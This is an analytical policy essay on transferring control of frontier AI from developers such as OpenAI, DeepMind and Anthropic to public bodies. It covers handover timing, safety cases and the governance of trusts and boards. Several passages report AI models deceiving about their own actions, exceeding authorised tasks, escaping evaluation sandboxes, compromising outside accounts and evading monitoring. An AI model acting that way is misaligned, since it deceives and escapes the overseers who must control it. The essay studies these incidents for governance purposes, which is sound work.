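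On 26 April 2026, the day before OpenAI announced its new Microsoft terms, Altman (2026) set out five principles for the company in *Our principles*: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The charter's promise to stop and assist is absent, as Desmarais (2026) noted in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. Altman wrote instead that he expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work".

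That sentence could cover a pause, and it brings in governments, which the charter's promise did not. But it does not specify a trigger, and it assumes that OpenAI will resume its own work afterwards. Altman also wrote that democratic processes should shape key decisions about AI, so that AI companies do not make them alone, but he gave no date, measurement or procedure for this either. He promised, under the heading of adaptability, to be open about when, how and why the company's principles change, but the document does not explain why the old promise is missing.

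The charter still stands, at least formally. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that it remained on OpenAI's website with the promise intact. OpenAI also made commitments about the charter to two American states in October 2025, when it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the corporation to publish the charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The Delaware commitments go further by including the use of the charter's principles in the corporation's mission (Delaware News, 2025).

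It is unclear whether a state could enforce the promise. A company can comply with a duty to publish a document by leaving it online, and Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as compliant on that basis. Delaware's wording better supports the argument that the company must act on the charter, but the charter leaves the specifics to future agreements. In its June 2026 public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the five April principles. Not For Private Gain asked the company to state in its first annual report on its mission whether it still holds to the promise and how it would carry it out.

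### The arithmetic of starting in time

AI systems keep improving while a handover is under way, so the trigger has to fire well before they reach the level that worries people. METR, one of OpenAI's four assessors, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Over the longer period from 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months.

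Suppose that a handover takes 18 months and should be complete when AI systems can do month-long tasks, meaning 167 working hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it doubles four and a half times during the handover and grows about 23-fold. The handover therefore has to start when systems manage tasks of 167 ÷ 23, or about 7 hours. The general rule is:

starting level = target level ÷ 2^(length of handover ÷ doubling time)

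| Doubling time | Growth in 18 months | Task length at which the handover must start | Had systems passed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | about 71-fold | about 2.3 hours | Yes, by August 2025 |
| four months | about 23-fold | about 7.4 hours | Yes, by February 2026 |
| seven months | about 6-fold | about 28 hours | METR's tests cannot reliably tell |

METR estimates about 3.6 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The seven-month rate seems to leave more time, since the handover could wait until systems reached 28 hours. But METR warned in May 2026 that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An agreement based on this measure might therefore fail to trigger the handover even after systems had passed the agreed level.

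Systems had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. They would do month-long tasks around January 2027 if that horizon doubles every 89 days, around May 2027 if it doubles every four months, and in spring 2028 if it doubles every seven months. To finish by then, an 18-month handover would have had to start in July 2025, November 2025 or about October 2026, all of which have passed.

The trends behind these results may not continue, and METR's tasks are mostly in software, where answers are easy to check. A system counted as able to do month-long tasks would still fail half of them. Month-long tasks may also be the wrong threshold, since a system could be dangerous before it can do them, or could do them without giving its owner much power over anybody. The calculation is more useful for estimating how much warning a handover needs than for predicting when control becomes urgent.

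The length of the handover matters as much as the doubling time, and the handover may take longer than 18 months. The OpenAI restructuring gave the company a year to appoint a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. Not For Private Gain found that the company had not done so after ten months. Moving authority to a new public body would involve far more than one appointment.

A recipient that had prepared in advance could move faster. With a four-month doubling time, a six-month handover could start when systems reached about 59 hours instead of 7. But 59 hours is far above the 16 hours that METR can measure reliably. Systems would take about 13 or 14 months to go from 16 hours to 167, so any shorter handover would have to start at a level the tests cannot confirm. Its trigger would have to be a better measure, a date or somebody's judgment.

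The charter's two-year forecast would allow an 18-month handover with six months to spare. With a four-month doubling time, however, the horizon grows 64-fold in two years. OpenAI would have had to make its forecast, and begin helping a competitor based on it, when systems could manage tasks of about 2.6 hours.

### Too early or too late

If control passes too early, the recipient does not yet know what it needs to control. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce dangerous capabilities, so they recommend low limits, even though this would mean giving up some useful systems. Early rules can also target the wrong thing. For example, a law based on the size of training runs could fail to cover what reasoning models gain from extra computing power after training. A body that took over before it had enough skilled staff would also have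 to rely on the developer for advice on how to govern it.

If control passes too late, the recipient may be unable to get what it wants, even if it knows exactly what that is. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. Restraining development does not require a government to take authority over any system, but a government that cannot stop a developer's project is unlikely to be able to take it over either.

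Barnett starts from a plan in which governments gather AI chips into monitored data centres and prohibit training above a certain size. He lists 15 ways the plan could become harder or impossible to carry out. Chips could spread to untracked places, or developers could learn to train one model across many small sites. Research could reduce the computing power needed to build a dangerous system. A developer could build such a system before the restrictions begin, or countries could refuse inspections.

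Some of these changes would be much harder to undo than others. Barnett classes the political influence of AI companies as reversible. He considers society's dependence on AI difficult to reverse, and improvements in training methods almost impossible to reverse because people cannot unlearn them. He cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Over an 18-month handover, it would fall by a factor of between 5 and about 460. A training run that needs 100,000 chips at the start would need about 19,000 at the end on the slow estimate and about 215 on the fast one. A cluster of 19,000 chips would still fill a large data centre, but one of 215 would be much easier to hide.

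Creating the dangerous model complicates a handover more than any other change. Training leaves copies of the weights on many machines, and Barnett argues that nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted them all, and that a developer could extract the weights from secure hardware much more easily than an outsider could. A recipient that took custody late could therefore never be certain that it had the only copy. It would avoid this problem by taking over the decision to train the next model before training begins, when no copies of that model exist.

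The main difficulty, according to Barnett, is that none of these processes has a clear point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether a system could improve itself into something catastrophic. Governments might recognise the limit only after passing it, so he concludes that they should act early instead of waiting for a clearer signal.

This is a good argument for measures that are cheap and easy to undo, such as Barnett's recommendations to track chips, develop ways to monitor their use, require companies to report capabilities and incidents, and talk to rival countries. It is a weaker argument for transferring all of a developer's powers now, because a premature handover can also do lasting damage if the recipient uses its new authority badly. Without a reliable warning sign, it is also hard to show that there is still time to act,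 or that time will soon run out. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Scher and colleagues, so their agreement on the need for early action is not independent.

### Passing control in stages

A staged handover could avoid some of the damage from moving too early or too late. The recipient would get information first, while it is still learning, and the power to decide later. The satellite organisation Intelsat started in a similar way, under an interim agreement that left the permanent terms for later.

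Scher and colleagues sketch a path of this kind in an appendix to their draft agreement. They present it as a hypothetical scenario and not as a recommendation. Its purpose is to halt progress towards superintelligence until the world can build it safely, so states would mainly restrict developers instead of taking over their systems. The path has six stages:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, begin to share information and start research on methods of verification.
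2. They open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, and give notice of large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits on training, test ways to verify how each side uses its chips, and bring in other countries.
4. The full agreement takes effect, with its limits on training, chips and research.
5. The world works on the problems it has to solve before anyone can safely build superintelligence, including alignment and the concentration of power.
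6. The world puts the solutions into practice and builds superintelligence under continued safety and coordination measures.

Governments gain knowledge in the first two stages without taking any decision away from developers. By the fourth stage, they share the power to decide whether anyone may train a more capable model. This order suits governments that start with little expertise, and it lets each side test the other's honesty before relying on it.

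The sketch has no triggers between stages, such as a date or measurement that would force the move from yearly reports to limits on training. Governments could stay in the second stage indefinitely while capability kept growing, and with a four-month doubling time, the horizon grows eightfold between yearly reports. The sketch also does not specify who would certify that the problems in the fifth stage had been solved. That decision would matter more than any earlier one because it would permit building superintelligence.

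A staged handover by a developer would need to fill both gaps. To fill the first, a handover agreement could borrow from the October 2025 Microsoft terms, under which Microsoft's rights to research methods were to last until the expert panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The agreement could give outside assessors access immediately and transfer the decision on training a successor when they report a given capability or on a fixed date, whichever comes first. The developer could then gain nothing by delaying the test beyond that date. It could still try to change the date, as Microsoft and OpenAI changed theirs, so any amendment would also have to require the consent of somebody outside the company.

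## What would have to be true before a handover?

Even if a trigger starts a handover on time, the handover can go badly. The model might misbehave for its new controller, the recipient might be incompetent or corrupt, or a rival might race ahead while control changes hands. A handover agreement therefore also needs conditions that the parties check before transferring any authority. These conditions concern the AI system, the recipient, and the developers and countries outside the agreement.

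### The system

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty under which several governments would build AGI together. The project would aim for AGI that is "safe", "secure" and "beneficial", which Forethought defines as follows:

- **Safe:** the project has tested its models extensively to minimise the risk of losing control of them, and the models cannot help rogue actors carry out catastrophic plans, such as developing new biological weapons.
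- **Secure:** nobody can steal the models, even with a state-level cyberattack, and nobody can realistically alter them into unsafe ones.
- **Beneficial:** the AGI helps people reason, decide and cooperate better, helps protect individual rights, and helps people live longer and happier lives.

The standard for keeping control requires only thorough testing, while the standard for security is close to absolute. None of the definitions directly excludes a system that obeys a single president. Forethought covers loyalty elsewhere in the treaty, where member states would set limits on the model specification that should prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person.

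Unlike a new project, a handover requires the model to keep following its specification after the people in charge have changed.

Safety-critical industries answer this kind of question with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The writer typically starts with one claim, splits it into smaller ones and supplies evidence for each. A handover changes the context by bringing in new staff, users and perhaps data centres. The recipient would have to redo every part of the developer's case that depends on who runs the model.

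Suppose the main claim is that a recipient can run a model without the model breaking into anyone else's computers. That claim could rest on three smaller ones: the model stays within its task, network restrictions stop it if it strays, and monitors notice in time if the restrictions fail. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes similar layers of protection. Events in 2026 provided evidence on all three smaller claims, mostly against them.

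On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes described its own actions inaccurately, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was also better at completing complex tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles.

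OpenAI found the problem before release, which counts in favour of its tests. But the newer version was less reliable than the older one in these two respects, even though the same company had built both. A less experienced recipient that retrained a model on a new specification should expect similar problems.

OpenAI's containment also failed more than once. Digital Trends reports that in the July attack on Hugging Face, agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation, compromised outside accounts and gained access to Hugging Face's systems. In September another agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The September incident was much less serious, but it happened after OpenAI had about two months to learn from the first.

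OpenAI wrote in November that models "have become increasingly difficult to monitor" as they have grown more capable. If that continues, a safety case that is good enough for one model may not be for its successor.

Several imperfect layers of protection can work well together if they fail independently. If three layers each failed one time in ten, all three would fail together only one time in a thousand. If they always failed together, the combined protection would fail one time in ten, the same as a single layer. A model that hides what it is doing can defeat both the tests of its behaviour and the monitoring, so a safety case has to examine what could defeat several layers at once.

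According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would produce an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it.

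A recipient would also need a safety assessor it could trust. OpenAI wants several senior managers to review each safety case and have a veto over the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, but these managers would all work for the developer. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, thezvi reports. That body would have to show it was independent of its founders before a recipient could rely on its assessments.

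Outsiders also have few figures they can check. OpenAI has published perplexity scores for its models, but they come from its internal code and third parties cannot verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between companies and do not measure gains from step-by-step reasoning.

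There is less public evidence about theft, since developers have good reason to keep the weak points in their defences secret. Anthropic's recent decisions suggest it does not yet consider its protection good enough for its next model. It postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, from November to January 2027 to protect the weights better and improve alignment, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It will wait longer if the improvements are still inadequate then.

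Transferring custody could increase the risk of theft, because more people would have access to the weights and more buildings would store them. Forethought expects security to become harder as more countries take part, although it thinks government involvement could provide better security than private companies have.

Protecting a model from alteration depends largely on protecting its weights from theft, since a thief could retrain it. Even people without the weights can often get around the model's limits. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that users can fairly easily write inputs that make frontier models produce output their developers tried to prevent.

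### The recipient

A recipient needs enough technical skill to find the mistakes in a safety case. It could hire a developer to build the models, as Forethought proposes, but it would still need its own experts to judge the developer's work. Otherwise it would have formal authority but depend on the developer for every decision. The best evidence of competence would be a record of testing models, finding faults the developer had missed and making decisions on time.

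A recipient is legitimate if the people affected by its decisions have good reason to accept its authority, for example because they can vote it out. A legitimate recipient may not be competent, and vice versa, because a few companies and countries have most of the expertise, while the decisions affect everyone. Including more countries makes a body more representative, but it also adds governments to consult and places from which someone could steal the model's weights.

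Forethought's comparison of possible AI projects describes a trade-off between legitimacy and practicality. It considers a coalition of democracies more legitimate than a project run by the United States alone, but also more bureaucratic, so the coalition could fall behind competitors or lose control of AI through incompetence. A project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate still, but less feasible and more vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council. For the coalition, Forethought proposes nine founding countries, chosen for their intelligence ties and their place in the chip supply chain. These countries contain less than a tenth of the world's population, and Forethought admits that this is unjust to most people outside them.

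Legitimacy can also improve competence. Forethought notes that foreign experts may be reluctant to help the United States build AGI if that would leave the country wholly dominant, and that a shared project could attract them. A representative body could set the goals and leave technical decisions to expert staff, as long as it understood enough to know when to overrule or dismiss them.

The recipient should have internal checks that prevent one leader or faction from taking it over. Forethought argues that members of a coalition would demand such checks because each would fear the others. It also argues that the median leader in a group of democracies is much less likely to want authoritarian power than a leader picked at random.

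That second effect could be large. Suppose one leader in ten would abuse control of AGI, and nine countries have equal votes and independent politics. The chance that at least five of the nine leaders would abuse it is about one in 1,100, compared with one in ten for a single country.

Real coalitions would be less safe than this, because authoritarian movements can spread from one country to another and votes may be unequal. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would have 52% of the votes and could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as setting limits on the specification, deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. An ambitious president would therefore have reason to present a major decision as an ordinary one, so someone other than the president would have to decide which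 decisions are major.

Such checks are hard to test in advance, because they matter most when a powerful person wants to break them. A recipient's past can give some evidence, such as whether its courts or officials have successfully resisted its leader.

### The surroundings

A handover may slow the developer down while its rivals continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. An 18-month handover that stopped development throughout would therefore last about three times as long as the American lead.

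Many handovers would not require the developer to stop training. For example, a public body could receive a veto over releases. But if the body used its veto often, the developer would earn less and might fall behind its rivals, so their behaviour would still matter.

A limit that binds all leading developers and that outsiders can verify would be good evidence for this condition. As of late 2026, there are mainly voluntary steps by individual companies. OpenAI says its September pause in training hurt its competitive position, and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Neither that pause nor Anthropic's delay binds any other developer. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the binding agreement they propose does not yet exist.

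Countries outside the agreement also need assurances they can believe. Forethought proposes offering countries that refrain from frontier training a share of the profits, paid access to models, trade in AI products, and a promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. These countries could see whether the money and access arrived. The sovereignty promise is less credible, because a project with a decisive strategic advantage could break it without fear of punishment. Countries that make essential chip equipment could threaten to withhold it, but most countries have no comparable leverage.

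Finally, people need to be able to reverse mistakes. Returning to an earlier version of a model may not be enough, because developers use models to generate training data and grade other models, so a fault can pass to successors. OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to track these uses so they can undo the effects, according to IT之家. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new top model for research to improve the next generation, Mynavi News reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days for models much more capable than earlier ones.

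The transfer of authority should be reversible too. Forethought describes its treaty as an interim arrangement, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. But five years with AGI could be long enough for the project to become too powerful for its members to replace.

### Who would judge the conditions?

The best-known public demand for conditions of this kind concerns building superintelligence. On 22 October 2025, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it had "strong public buy-in" and there was a "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build it safely and keep it under control. The signatories included the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence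 Ban* (2025), and the AI Safety Newsletter later counted more than 50,000 signatories.

The statement does not cover who should control a superintelligence once it exists. A handover agreement could still borrow its two conditions, but would have to specify who judges whether they have been met, because the statement does not.

A panel of experts might judge whether there is scientific consensus, or an international authority like the one OpenAI suggested in 2023 might do so. Choosing the experts would be difficult, because many people with the most relevant knowledge work for developers, and excluding them would remove much of the panel's expertise. The judge would also need to know how much disagreement a "broad" consensus allows.

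Scher and colleagues suggest more specific conditions for ending a halt in AI development. Alignment researchers might need a record of solving problems over several years and an established consensus that their methods work on superintelligence. The world might also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project. A panel could check the record, but it would still have to judge whether success with weaker systems would carry over to much stronger ones.

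Public support is easier to measure, but just as hard to define. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, cites an American poll that the institute released with the statement. In the poll, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the current unregulated development. Someone can reject unregulated development and still want regulated companies to move quickly, so the 5% figure does not show, as the institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded, that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence.

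A poll in one country cannot show that people elsewhere consent. Anyone judging public support would need to know whose support counts, how large a majority is "strong", and whether one vote is enough or support has to last. If a developer or government could choose the question and the date, it could wait for a favourable moment.

### Conditions for reversible and irreversible handovers

Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, so it needs stronger evidence than a temporary veto over releases. The table gives a reasonable minimum of evidence for each kind of handover.

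| Condition | If the parties can reverse the handover | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| The model follows its specification | At least as reliably as under the developer | Reliably under any future controller, with years of evidence |
| Nobody can make it dangerous | The controller can detect changes and restore an earlier version | Nobody who obtains it can retrain it into a dangerous model |
| Nobody can steal it | The handover adds no serious weakness | Protection holds against states, or theft would do no serious harm |
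| The recipient is competent | It can judge the decisions it takes over | It can govern much stronger successors too |
| The recipient is legitimate | It has a lawful mandate with an end date | The people affected have given broad and lasting consent |
| No leader or faction can capture it | No one person can use the power alone | The checks would survive a leader determined to remove them |
| Rivals do not race ahead | Needed only if the handover slows the developer | Verified limits bind every serious rival |
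| Outsiders have assurances | They know the terms and can see whether the parties keep them | They can enforce the promises themselves |
| People can correct mistakes | Someone outside the recipient can take the power back | No longer possible, so the other conditions must be stricter |

Every handover needs a competent recipient, a lawful mandate and some protection against one-person control. Only a handover that nobody can reverse also needs limits on all rivals and guarantees that outsiders can enforce. A handover can be irreversible even if it has a formal end date. For example, if a government takes custody of the weights and its armed forces come to depend on the model, the developer has no practical way to get the weights back.

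In late 2026, a temporary veto over releases is much closer to meeting its conditions than any irreversible transfer is. The developer would keep the weights, so the veto would add little risk of theft. A mistaken refusal would usually only delay a product. A mistaken approval could do lasting harm, but developers can already make that mistake on their own. The incidents at OpenAI and the trend in monitoring are strong reasons against an irreversible handover of a much stronger system.

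### Could the conditions delay a handover forever?

A developer could endorse all these conditions and use them to stay in charge. It can always find another test to run, and no recipient can prove that it will never come under a bad leader. A developer that waits until every doubt is gone may keep control indefinitely.

The policy writer Dean Ball objected to the October 2025 statement because he did not see how existing research could continue if something were prohibited "until proven safe", thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball also feared that enforcing such a prohibition would require a global organisation with almost unchecked power. One reader asked whether any technology had ever met the statement's two criteria.

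thezvi replied that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe, and that the right standard is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, taking into account the cost of not building it. Another participant in the debate pointed out that societies already ban technologies they consider unsafe without giving anyone centralised power. Tegmark compared the statement to early calls to ban child labour, which came before anyone had defined "child" or "labour" precisely. Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are much easier to put into practice. A campaign can leave the details until later, but a handover agreement cannot, because the developer would exploit any vague condition.

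A better reply is to restrict what the developer may do until the conditions are met. The October 2025 statement would bar everyone from building superintelligence in the meantime, so a developer would gain nothing from delay. A handover agreement could likewise bar the developer from training a stronger model until the current one meets the conditions on the system. A model that ignores its limits, or that its developer cannot protect from theft, is dangerous in the developer's hands too.

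Stopping also has drawbacks. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he expects great benefits from it, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Anthropic would be the one deciding whether that was true. Scher and colleagues favour a halt that could last decades, but they accept that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the halt and building superintelligence themselves.

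The conditions on the recipient need a different rule, because neither the recipient nor the developer will be perfect. The fair test is whether the recipient would use a particular power better than the developer does now. As in a staged handover, the recipient should get access to frontier models before it has to prove that it can judge them. For a reversible power, the agreement could then set a date on which authority passes unless an independent judge finds that the recipient would do worse. To stop the handover, the developer would have to produce evidence against it and could no longer just ask for more evidence that the recipient is ready.

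## Have developers set up bodies that could take control from them?

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each set up a small group of trustees that can overrule the company or its owner. Each member either comes from inside the company or was chosen by the company or the existing members, and the public has no vote. This arrangement is simpler than handing a power to an outside recipient on a fixed date, which would be new.

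### DeepMind's ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, and Google bought it in January 2014 for $600 million. Hassabis had spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that would give DeepMind Google's money and computing power but leave it in charge of its own work. Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine 1843, that before the sale the two companies had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement.

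The contract gave an ethics board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind created it, and barred Google from taking over DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally. Hodson's source said that senior London barristers had drafted the agreement and that it gave DeepMind solid legal backing. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board. If so, the arrangement would have done more to protect the founders from Google than to protect the public from either the founders or Google.

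Hodson's account of the contract relies on one unnamed person, and DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about it. Later articles made stronger claims. 9to5Google wrote that the board would have "sole control" of any AGI, and The Verge wrote that the board owned it. The difference matters because an owner can sell or license a technology, while a board with some control over it might only be able to block its use. These accounts also leave open who would decide that DeepMind had built AGI, a question that also troubled OpenAI and Microsoft in their own contract.

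Outsiders could not tell whether the board was working. Three years after Google bought DeepMind, the Guardian published an article titled *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*

A more visible panel at DeepMind had little power. In February 2016 Suleyman started a health division that handled British patients' records, and he appointed an Independent Review Panel to oversee it. That year he wrote that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. In November 2018 Google announced its own health division, and five days later news broke that DeepMind's division would become part of it. Partner hospitals had three days' notice, according to Hodson. DeepMind replied that no contract had moved to Google yet and that none would without the hospital's consent.

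One panel member, Mike Bracken, had already resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was window-dressing. People familiar with the event told Hodson that Bracken had asked for powers like those of a company's non-executive directors, and that Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind did not recall this. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, defended it, saying that members owed no duty of confidentiality and could speak openly. They could therefore criticise the company, but they had no vote on who would run the health division.

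In May 2021, Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal that DeepMind had also spent years negotiating with Google to give the whole company an independent legal structure of the kind nonprofits use, and that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind's work would instead come under a review board that Olson described as "staffed mostly by senior Google executives". The Verge noted that she did not mention what had happened to the original ethics board.

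DeepMind was in a weak bargaining position in those talks because it depended on its owner's money. Hodson reports that it lost £282 million in 2017 and earned £54 million from services to other companies in Google's parent group, Alphabet. Hodson thought Hassabis had leverage besides the contract, including good publicity and the loyalty of his researchers, whom Google did not want to lose to a competitor.

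Staff loyalty gives leverage only while the staff stay. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Several well-known London researchers had recently left for Anthropic. Staff told Fortune, in *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), that work was gradually moving to Google's headquarters in California. Google disputed that power was shifting and said the unit would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

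Google DeepMind still has internal review bodies. Its Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates projects against the company's AI principles and advises the teams working on them. Two of the unit's executives chair it, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, and Legg leads a separate council on AGI safety. These councils may give good advice, but they are part of the management that an independent board would have to restrain.

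### OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a commercial arm in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board kept legal control of both. It could dismiss the chief executive at any time, even before AGI, and investors had no vote on the decision.

The board used this power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

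WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board, found that the old directors had acted within their discretion, though his conduct had not required them to dismiss him. The directors were vulnerable because they needed employees to keep the company running and Microsoft to keep supplying computing power, and they had given staff very little explanation. A body that takes over a developer's legal powers can fail in the same way if the people who train and run the models leave.

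The directors had also lacked information. One of them, Helen Toner, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

Someone who thinks the dismissal was a mistake could find it encouraging that the employees reversed it within a week. Employees are a useful check on trustees who act badly, but they can just as easily defeat trustees who act well, particularly when stopping a project would cost the employees money.

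In December 2024, OpenAI itself threatened the nonprofit's control by proposing that a public benefit corporation run the business and the nonprofit become a wealthy shareholder. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It restructured on those terms in October 2025.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety and security committee can order the company to halt even a release that the company's own risk thresholds would permit. OpenAI also promised the two states that the company's directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security. The foundation therefore has substantial power over deployment, and it can use that power without declaring an emergency or proving that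 AGI exists.

But nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The only exception in the first ten months after the restructuring was the chair of the safety committee. To overrule the company's board, the foundation's directors would therefore usually have to overrule themselves. The foundation also holds most of its wealth in OpenAI shares and share rights, so stopping a profitable model would reduce the money it can give away.

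The states are therefore the most independent part of the arrangement. In American law, a charity's purpose is enforced mainly by a state's attorney general, who answers to voters or to elected officials. The attorneys general had influence in 2025 because OpenAI needed to avoid a legal fight over its restructuring. They would have less influence over an everyday decision to release a model, which needs no approval from either state.

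### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors may weigh investors' profits against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the company added a trust to this standard corporate form because it wanted somebody other than investors to choose directors. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that let it elect a growing number of directors.

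Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees elect their successors.

The trust now elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It can also remove the directors it elects. It cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but its four directors could if they voted together. The trust has no direct power over training, releases or the weights. thezvi adds that one of the four seats is "trickier" than the others. If the trust could not choose freely for that seat, it would be sure of only three of the seven directors,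 which is not a majority.

Critics have worried for years that shareholders could take these powers away. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* drew attention to a rule that lets a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. A legal account it quotes describes the rule as a "failsafe" that protects shareholders from the trustees. According to the same account, the company and certain long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust agreement. The account does not list the general public, whom the trust is supposed to benefit, among those who can enforce it.

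The trust's security depends heavily on the size of the majority needed to change it. Longterm Wiki (2026), a machine-made reference site, lists two routes for doing so under the rules that applied before Anthropic sold shares to the public. One required 85% of the voting power, and the other depended on 75% of the voting stock held by the founders. Outside investors would find it hard to use either route against the founders, so the trust was fairly safe from Google or Amazon but less safe from the founders.

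### The trust after the stock market listing

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, raising $81.3 billion by selling about 980 million shares at $83 each. The trust kept its majority on the board. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters through Founder LLC, which owns a single Class F share. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each remaining founder gets one vote on how to vote that share. If a simple majority decides, four founders can control every ordinary shareholder vote, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose.

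On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders need employees' support to overrule the trust. Employees have their own Class E shares, which carry votes on special matters but no claim on profits. How many of these shares an employee holds depends almost entirely on how much Anthropic stock they have pledged to charity. This gives more say to people who will gain less personally from a high share price and so may be more willing to back a costly safety decision. But they still work for the founders, and no outsider takes part in the decision.

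The founders also have a lot to lose from a long halt. Financial Express lists each of them as owning between 241 and 245 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. The trustees have no such stake. If the founders and trustees disagreed about a profitable but dangerous model, the founders could take the decision away from the trustees, provided the employees agreed.

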